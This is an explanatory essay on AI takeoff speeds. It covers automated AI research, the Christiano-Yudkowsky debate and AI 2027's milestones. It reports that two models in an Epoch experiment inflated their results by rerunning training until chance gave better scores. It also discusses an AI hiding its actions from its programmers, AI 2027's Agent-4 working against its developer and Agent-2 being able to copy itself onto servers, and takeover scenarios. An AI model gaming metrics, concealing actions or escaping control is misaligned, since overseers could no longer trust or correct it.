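*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI that tested this directly. The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to train AI after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that described this method.

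On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. Accounting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15 per cent, and Sol seemed to have achieved this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the human method even though they had probably learned about it in training. Owen and Bye therefore conclude that having a good idea and carrying it out are both obstacles.

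This result comes from one task, compared against one human method, and newer systems may soon do better. It is still good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not keep a self-improvement loop going alone. An AI that overstates its gains is a particular problem for such a loop, because it may build each new version on improvements that do not exist.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites a post by Theo Jaffee, who notes from OpenAI's data that AI has not yet fully automated even the smaller pieces of research.

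An agent that completed half of its small tasks would be far from able to run a whole project. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and every one had to succeed, the agent would finish it about once in 1,000 attempts. This estimate exaggerates the difficulty because it assumes that the tasks are independent and that the agent gets no second tries. But it shows why an agent that succeeds at only some short tasks would still need people.

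### Naam, Patel and the strength of the loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about technology, expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion. Smith summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability adds less speed than the last, steady progress requires exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet of acceleration.

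Later evidence undercuts the last of these reasons. Less than two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The point about cost has held up better. Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

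*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) treats AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of its progress in AI research. In 2023, leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks AI research rewards the same combination of persistence and wide knowledge as mathematics. He gives the example of the transformer, which he says researchers could have assembled from existing work about two years earlier.

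Toby Ord objected that current AI is good at proving things but shows little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and have managed without much new theory. He also cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

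The more serious difficulty is that a computer may not be able to check AI research as easily as it checks a proof. One critic, Cindy Wu, argued that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a system can raise its score on a badly chosen test without becoming more capable. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that recent gains from better training data came mainly from filtering data and generating more of it, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

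Epoch AI's experiment supports Wu on this point. The models had a clear numerical target and exploited random variation in it. Patel is probably right that AI research has more usable measures than most work, but judging a training run is slower, more expensive and noisier than judging a proof.

Patel expects automated research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. If the steps between leading models stayed the same size, the average stage would shrink from 45 days in 2025 to about a week. He forecasts that in 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is well short of Chalmers's AI++. His forecast therefore implies many short stages, with more after 2030.

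A formal model in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a result between the two sides. In the model, the number of researchers and computers is fixed, and AI progress keeps accelerating only if AI can perform a growing share of research tasks and get more work from each computer, with both improving fast enough. Both are necessary because the remaining human tasks would hold up progress if AI only became more efficient, while an AI that only learned new tasks would have to spread the same computers across more and more kinds of work.

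Tadepalli measures each effect by how many times it doubles when total research doubles. Both numbers must exceed one for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks, measured by the limit that human work places on research, and 1.07 for efficiency. The estimates are so uncertain that both exceed one in only 49 per cent of his simulations, and he warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion.

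Even if both conditions hold, the takeoff might not be hard. In Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 eventually makes each doubling of total research take about 5 per cent less time than the one before. If the first of ten such doublings took 12 months, all ten would take about eight years. For each doubling to take half as long as the last, the return would have to be 2, near the top of his 95 per cent interval for the weaker effect.

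### Computing power and physical experiments

Tadepalli counts only the computers that run AI researchers. Those researchers would also need computers to test their ideas and train their successors, and thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner. Infinitely fast thinking can at most double the pace of a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments, or increase it tenfold if waiting takes a tenth of the time.

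Running more copies of an AI does not automatically remove this limit. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as companies add agents and computing power, the agents will repeat one another's work and lose more of their effort to friction. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that many agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues more generally that feedback loops eventually reach a limit. For example, smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated. But a limit prevents a hard takeoff only if AI reaches it before superintelligence, and the smartphone example gives no reason to think it will.

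Experiments in the physical world are slower still. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates researchers who must find useful ideas by testing them one at a time. More intelligent researchers choose better ideas to test, but their tests take just as long. When physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones, a superintelligent researcher finished almost nine times as fast as an ordinary one. But even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 for the digital tests.

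Those assumptions favour the conclusion, since a cleverer scientist might design one experiment that settles several questions. Luuk also accepts that the limit largely doesn't apply to purely digital work, and most AI research is digital. So physical delays are more likely to slow the supply of new chips, or what AI does with its intelligence, than the early improvement of its software.

Yudkowsky's scenario includes such a delay. In it, the AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories and uses the resulting molecules to build tiny factories. The fastest laboratories he mentions need up to 72 hours to deliver. He saw the protein problem as a threshold that a self-improving AI might reach on its way to superintelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem in 2020, but AlphaFold did nothing else and no takeoff followed.

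### A hard takeoff with no intermediate systems

A short takeoff can still produce many intermediates, since a program that improves by a thousandth every hour produces thousands of them. There are none only if a single improvement takes a system from human level or below to superintelligence. Yudkowsky considers an extreme version, in which a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds, and says that even he does not find it plausible.

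For a hard takeoff to produce no intermediate intelligences, the improvement would have to work on existing computers, because waiting for better ones would give people time to run weaker versions. It also could not depend on a long series of experiments by increasingly capable systems. No other group could have a system between human level and superintelligence at the time, because that system would be an intermediate. And if the improvement were a long training run, like AlphaGo Zero's three days of practice, we would have to leave the program's partly trained versions out of the count.

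The number of intermediates also depends on how ability is measured. Some AI systems already count as intermediates if judged by their strongest ability, but none so far do if judged by their weakest. A single improvement could in principle remove every remaining weakness and take AI far beyond people in all of those areas. The largest recent step that outsiders have measured, Claude Mythos Preview, covered about eight months of ordinary progress.

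## Christiano's soft takeoff and the weaker systems that come first

Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before anyone builds a superintelligence. In 2018 he defined this kind of slow takeoff as one in which world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. If he is right, AI systems weaker than superintelligence will be in wide use for at least four years.

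### Growth that passes the test and growth that fails it

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. AI Impacts asked whether anything in history was faster than a slow takeoff in this sense. Christiano chose a threshold he thought would exceed historical precedent, though he said the agricultural revolution, sped up 10,000 times, would probably come close.

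The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through an example. Suppose AI can replace people in any job, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in one year when AI goes from producing about as much as people to producing about three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output grows from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent, which almost doubles the total, and growth in human output completes the doubling.

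The table assumes that human output grows by 3 per cent a year in the two AI cases. In the first row, AI has no visible effect until the last year. In every row, year 5 is the first year in which output doubles.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total growth, years 1–4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, then a leap | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 1.22 times | fails |
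| AI output quadruples every year | 4% | 5% | 12% | 36% | 100% | 1.67 times | fails |
| AI output triples every year | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 100% | 2.19 times | passes |

The second path is as smooth as the third but fails Christiano's test because it is faster. The test therefore measures speed, and a takeoff can fail it without any large jump between systems. Even the path that passes gives little warning, because two years before the doubling year starts, AI still produces only about a ninth as much as people do.

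The test does not determine the number of intermediate systems either. About 32 models would lead during the four-year doubling if a new one took the lead every 45 days, the average from April to November 2025, but only four would if the lead changed once a year.

### Why a slightly worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. If many groups are trying to build something, and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. AI that can make the economy grow by perhaps 50 per cent a year should therefore come before AI that can make it grow by 100 per cent. He expects the gap between the two to be years, not months or decades.

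He also argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A world-conquering AI can therefore arrive without warning only if every investor missed that opportunity.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement and expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it. In 2021 he described a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research progress twice as fast. The pace might double again after six months, then again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into the year after the first, so Christiano's slow takeoff would end about as abruptly as Yudkowsky's.

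Christiano also says that a slower takeoff brings more AI impact sooner. If superintelligence arrives on a given date, a slow takeoff means AI has already been transforming the economy for years by then. Yudkowsky objects that the date is not fixed. Someone who expects a slow takeoff usually expects superintelligence later, so they may expect less impact over the next few years than Yudkowsky does.

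Christiano's argument that weaker systems come first fails when a slightly worse version of a technology is almost useless, and he accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. The argument also fails when few people are working on a problem. He attributes AlphaGo's sudden success largely to the move from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and he doesn't expect a similar jump in a field where companies have already spent trillions of dollars.

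Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is that fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced human civilisation. He replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so large and easy improvements in those abilities could go unmade for a very long time. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company finally opens one, sales leap only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early.

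That greatly weakens the comparison, but it doesn't establish that AI will improve smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still found a modest set of changes to the brain that took humans from making stone handaxes to building nuclear plants, so such changes must be possible. He thought Christiano might well be right that AI developers would find general intelligence early, in a weak system. But a developer could then give that system 100 times as much computing power, and the next stage wouldn't necessarily take years.

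Astral Codex Ten also tries to convert evolutionary time into AI time, though it calls the comparison forced. The seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans are roughly the same fraction of 500 million years of animal evolution as one year is of the history of AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply at length, but its author became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

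### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted in 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued about it in an online chat. Yudkowsky agreed that weaker precursors would exist, but doubted that they would have proportionately weaker effects or come years earlier.

One of his examples is an AI that can completely hide its actions from its programmers. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean will come first, perhaps by only two hours. This earlier AI does nothing suspicious, because the programmers would catch it. It is nearly as capable as its successor but has almost no visible effect on the world.

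Regulation could hide progress in a similar way. Yudkowsky said that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay comes from approval, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little. A company might build a true self-driving car, but AI might end the world before the company got permission to sell it. He therefore expected world output to grow by about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence killed everyone. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build the factories, robots and solar panels that AI made possible.

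Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would recognise the right path in time. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most spending on transport went elsewhere. The AI that matters could likewise be what he called a "weird prototype" at the edge of a huge industry. It could receive a billion dollars before anyone else had invested even a hundred million in the same method. Christiano's argument is strongest if AI develops like computer chips, with many rivals making small improvements in a direction everyone can see.

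Both men had trouble finding a bet, because Yudkowsky's view allows almost anything to happen before the end. Some of their expectations did differ.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding assistants | income starts below $10 million a year, then roughly doubles each year | neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would be very surprising |
| Spending on AI and its hardware before superintelligence | perhaps trillions of dollars a year | largely ruled out |
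| World output growing by 10 per cent in a year before any catastrophe | very likely | hard to achieve, but possible |

Income from coding assistants has since grown much faster than Christiano forecast, but he was right that the assistants would become useful in steps. In 2021 he considered OpenAI's Codex, an early coding assistant, not yet useful. Many versions later, such systems write code and run experiments at AI companies. This is good evidence that useful precursors exist, but weaker evidence about whether they will double the economy, the point Yudkowsky disputed most.

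Christiano later tried to measure how much evidence AI's earnings provide about takeoff speed. Suppose that a fast takeoff could begin when AI earns anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each of the six powers of ten in that range equally likely. In a slow takeoff, AI passes through the whole range first. If yearly earnings reach $1 billion, about what he expected for 2023, without a fast takeoff, a third of the range is ruled out and the odds of a slow takeoff rise by half. At $100 billion, two thirds is ruled out and the odds are triple their starting value. Someone who began with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, Christiano's own figure according to Astral Codex Ten, would then put it at one in seven.

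The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that the chances are evenly spread. One critic replied that he believed in a fast takeoff but had no view on how much ordinary AI products would earn, much as the law of conservation of energy can't be used to work out how quickly tritium decays. Christiano also accepted a more troublesome exception, that takeoff could be fast if very advanced AI is only a few years away, because earlier systems would have no time to spread through the economy.

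### Many comparable minds at once

If slightly worse versions come first, there will be a sequence of intermediate intelligences, but not necessarily a population of many comparable minds that exist at the same time. For example, a program that replaced itself every hour would produce a long sequence, but only one version would exist at a time. A million copies of a single model would count as a population, even though they would all be at the same stage.

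Competition among developers would produce both. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a note on Issa Rice's wiki, suggests that Christiano expects the runners-up to have AI almost as capable as the leader's, which would let them resist the leader fairly effectively.

The science-fiction writer David Brin sees such rivalry as a safeguard because comparable AI systems could expose one another's misdeeds, as rival people and institutions do now. The essayist Brian Tomasik expects a gradual takeoff spread across society, in which many minds of similar ability would likewise keep any one of them in check.

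Having many systems is not enough for this safeguard to work. Copies of one model may share the same faults, and different systems might gain more by cooperating with one another against people. The rivals must also be close in ability, which becomes harder as takeoff speeds up. In 2025, a rival 45 days behind the leader trailed by about two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At ten times that rate of progress, the same delay would leave it about 20 points behind, more than the gap between skilled generalists and experts.

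### How one project could still pull ahead

Even in a soft takeoff, one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to take over the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance above 30 per cent, assuming a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast.

Christiano starts from military history, claiming that at several points in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent of a 30-year lead should shrink to between three years and about four months.

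Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get such a lead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Every project can use the discoveries that others publish, plus the ones it keeps to itself. The project with the most private discoveries therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more. He did not expect spying and leaks to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still made its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

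He later withdrew the main step because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If public discoveries make everyone ten times as fast and the leader still has only 100 extra ideas, the rival catches up in about five weeks. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

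But if every project keeps all its ideas secret, the lead need not shrink. He compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The more progress happens in secret, the better a project can hold its lead.

The original conclusion is still possible after the correction, but much less well supported. A reader asked whether the power to take over might depend on the number of extra ideas rather than on time, and Kokotajlo said it might. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably get a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead this way but doubted that a company could.

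Leads among AI companies averaged 45 days in 2025, well under the four months at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, though this average covers only released models.

### Measuring takeoff by time and by technology

Christiano's slow takeoff would have seemed fast to many of the experts who answered an earlier survey. Müller and Bostrom collected the replies in 2012 and 2013 and reported them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents to assume that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years.

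| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The average answers were 19 per cent for two years and 62 per cent for 30. Respondents therefore put an average of 43 per cent on an interval between two and 30 years, and 38 per cent on a longer one or on superintelligence never arriving. The overall median for 30 years probably overstates what AI researchers as a whole believed, because people who attended the conferences on general AI were by far the most confident and supplied 42 per cent of the replies. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates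 the kind of AI companies are building today.

The survey measured the time between two levels of ability. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both levels too vague, and thinks economic output is only one of the useful alternatives. Her measure is the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, robots, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, would happen in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields.

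If technology advanced ten times faster, it would take about seven years to reach the level otherwise expected in 2100. If it advanced 100 times faster, that would take less than nine months. If progress barely sped up, there would be no takeoff, which is what Cotra thinks most people who doubt the danger of AI expect.

In her fast scenario, AI automates AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then follow in months or even days. AI companies could build and replace dozens of intermediate systems during those first months without any of them showing up in her measure or Christiano's output figures. In her slow scenario, AI must also automate the factories and other physical work needed to produce it before progress can accelerate that much. People would see the effects earlier, but the world would still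 become unrecognisable within years.

Her measure also shows when a short lead would be decisive. A six-month lead is short in business, but it would be overwhelming if it gave one country weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's.

### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

In a November interview, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He used "superintelligence" to mean systems much better than people at almost everything. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen.

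The main reason is the automation of AI research. In *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, Nichols (2026) reports the same expectation from Christiano's lectures that month. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as seeing "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth". Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano also stresses how uncertain the timing is.

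A takeoff on that schedule would almost certainly fail the 2018 test if superintelligence quickly transformed the economy. If world output grew by 3 per cent a year in the three years to November 2026, it would have to grow by 83 per cent in the next year to complete a four-year doubling by November 2027. The takeoff could still pass if permits and construction held the economy back for years after superintelligence existed, because output might then double over four years before it doubled in one. But passing the test would no longer show that weaker systems had transformed the world first.

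Kokotajlo has criticised economic growth as a measure of takeoff speed for a similar reason. He thinks AI could put events beyond human control before growth accelerates at all.

The one-year forecast fits Christiano's precursor argument much better. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, probably in large part because of AI, which is close to the first doubling of research speed that Christiano described in 2021. If further doublings took six months, then three, and so on, the sequence would end about a year after METR's assessment, in autumn 2027. His slow takeoff therefore implies roughly the same timeline as the forecast, though the match is loose because METR studied one company and Christiano was describing the whole field.

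Whether this is still a soft takeoff depends on when it began. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that the best models passed the average human on technical tests in December 2022. Superintelligence in November 2027 would come almost five years later, which is slow enough to count as a soft takeoff. But models have not yet matched people at all cognitive work, and a takeoff measured from when they do would be hard, lasting less than a year. The dozens of leading models since 2022 are the weaker systems that Christiano predicted, but they have affected the economy much less than he expected by this stage.

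His one-in-three chance leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year, even without a slowdown, so he is not predicting that his test will fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

Others expect much more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If the first one-year doubling of output came in 2040, a four-year doubling could begin as late as 2036 and still pass Christiano's test.

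## AI 2027 and the milestones from automated coding to superintelligence

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff by what AI can do instead of by economic output. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. An AI counts as able to do a task even if nobody has used it for that task yet.

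He expected progress to accelerate along the way, because AI that can do some research tasks helps produce AI that can do more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how he divided AI research into many tasks and tracked progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Each task that AI takes over adds to the total research effort. More effort makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks.

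An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do every task as to do 20 per cent of them, and that people working without AI raise effective compute tenfold each year. Going from 20 per cent of tasks to all of them would take those people four years. If AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast during the second tenfold rise, twice as fast during the third and three times as fast during the fourth, those rises take eight, six and four months, and the total falls to two and a half years.

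Davidson's scale has no named stages, because the percentage can rise smoothly from 20 to 100. If a new model took the lead every 45 days, as happened in 2025, about 24 models would lead in three years. Most of them would still be worse than people at some kinds of work, because his interval ends roughly where strict definitions of human-level AI begin. He gave a 65 per cent chance that better software alone would keep accelerating progress after that interval. In the median such case, effective compute would rise by another factor of 100 to 1,000.

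### The successive systems in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff month by month at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for the takeoff, but their median dates were later. One of them suggests in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast case.

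| System | First appears | Ability | Research speed-up | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | codes well but struggles with long tasks | 1.5, later 2 | the public, from early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | nearly matches top experts at building and running experiments | 3 | OpenBrain |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | codes better than any human | 4, rising to 25 by August | OpenBrain, later some allied governments |
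| Agent-4 | September 2027 | does AI research better than any human | 50 | OpenBrain |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | far surpasses the best AI researchers | | OpenBrain, then officials, then the public by mid-2028 |

In *AI 2027*, a research speed-up of 3 means that a week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as three weeks without it. Overall progress speeds up less, because about half of it normally comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. In June, Agent-3 makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast, but overall progress is only about five times as fast.

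By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed. Despite their number, they improve algorithms only 50 times as fast as people would, because they have to share a limited number of computers for their experiments. At that rate, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against OpenBrain. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which by mid-2028 is far beyond the most gifted people in every field. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then, so the sequence of intermediates includes one that is less capable than its predecessor.

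Agent-1 is OpenBrain's best system for about a year, Agent-2 for two months, Agent-3 for six and Agent-4 for two.

### Four milestones and the time between them

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the dates. It sets four milestones and assumes that the computing power for training stops growing, so all progress comes from better software. The table's "human-only time" is how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help.

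| Milestone | Meaning | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | matches the best human coder in AI research, 30 times as fast and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | does the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | beats the best researcher by twice as much as the best beats the company's median one | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
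| Superintelligence | has a similar twofold lead at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | December 2027 |

A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times as fast, but its human colleagues would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimated several smaller gains in research speed. Faster coding would let a company concentrate its computers on the most promising project (1.5 to 3 times as fast), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and waste fewer of them on bugs (1.2 to 2 times). They multiplied these gains and two minor factors together to get an overall speedup of 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

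The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which AI 2027 rejected as too high. It used surveys of AI researchers instead. Staff who worked 30 times as fast on the same computers would make progress about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many staff would triple that speed-up, and making everyone as good as the best would multiply it by 2.5. Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which roughly halves the result, to 26. The factor of 2.5 comes from only eight people's answers. The figure of 5 for the coder also deserves less trust, since it comes from the method rejected for the researcher.

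The time from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher shows how the pieces fit together. The short version of the calculation in *AI 2027* assumes that people alone would need 3.5 years, or 42 months. The speed-up grows exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work advances. Dividing the work into quarters gives a close approximation:

| Part of the work | Human-only time | Typical speed-up | Calendar time |
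|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10.5 months | 6.1 | 52 days |
| Second quarter | 10.5 months | 9.1 | 35 days |
| Third quarter | 10.5 months | 13.7 | 23 days |
| Last quarter | 10.5 months | 20.4 | 16 days |
| **Total** | **42 months** | | **126 days** |

The answer is about four months, and the story allows five.

The human-only time is a guess that combines four possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25 per cent chance that the superhuman coder lacks only skills that can be trained with little computing power, which would take people about two years. They give 30 per cent to skills that need much more computing power and another 30 per cent to a missing scientific idea, either of which would take about five years. They give the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so there is no stage between them.

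For the next interval, AI 2027 assumes that each doubling of total research effort improves AI's research ability by a fixed factor. In its example, human-only work takes ten years to produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match the best, so total effort grows 1.5-fold between the two. The gap from the best researcher to the superintelligent one is twice the gap from the median to the best, so effort must grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to 33.75. The difference is 18.75 years, which rounds to the 19-year estimate.

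As the speed-up rises from 25 to 250, those 19 years of research would take less than four months. The next 95 years would take two months. In total, about 118 years of human research would fit into just under ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations also include much longer delays, and their median is about a year.

AI 2027 describes a hard takeoff with three intermediate stages that last five months, three months and one month. A developer who needs three months to test a system could barely finish testing the superhuman researcher before it became obsolete, and could not finish testing its successor in time.

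The later figures are extremely uncertain. The 80 per cent interval for the human-only time from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected longer stages, with medians of about half a year for the superhuman coder and a year for the superhuman researcher. *AI 2027* says the changes it places in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years, and the slow end of that range would be a soft takeoff.

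### Stages that only the company sees

Most of these intermediates never go on sale. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because the model could hack into servers and copy itself there, and partly because the company wants it for research. Outside OpenBrain, only a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. British government testers had an agreement to examine models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so the testers never see Agent-2.

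In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than Agent-3 but still better than the company's typical employee. The next major release is Agent-5, about a year later. Someone who followed only public releases would count one intermediate between human-level AI and superintelligence, while an OpenBrain researcher would count at least Agent-3, Agent-4 and the early Agent-5. The public learns of Agent-4 only because a whistleblower leaks a memo in October.

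Outsiders get no time to respond to a hidden stage, however long it lasts. If a company released none of its systems until it reached superintelligence, the public would experience a takeoff with no intermediates, even if the company had spent five years building and replacing them. Anthropic also has unreleased models, but the two that share dates with public models in METR's chart differ from those models far less than the hidden systems in AI 2027 differ from the public ones.

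More rivals can also mean several systems at each stage. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two competitors that are only one month behind as 2027 begins, because several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026. These systems may still differ widely in ability, because at the pace of September 2027 in the original story, a one-month lag equals about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

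### A later model with a slower takeoff

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* forecasts with a new model. It divides the route to superintelligence into three periods:

1. AI takes over coding. This period ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), for which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.
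3. AI improves itself without human researchers. It passes the level of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the most demanding definition of human-level AI in the opening section, and then superintelligence.

The new SAR is easier to reach than the superhuman researcher in *AI 2027*, because it doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as people or run in 30 times as many copies. The project counts a system as TED-AI if it could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the US, given three months of preparation and a large technology company's resources.

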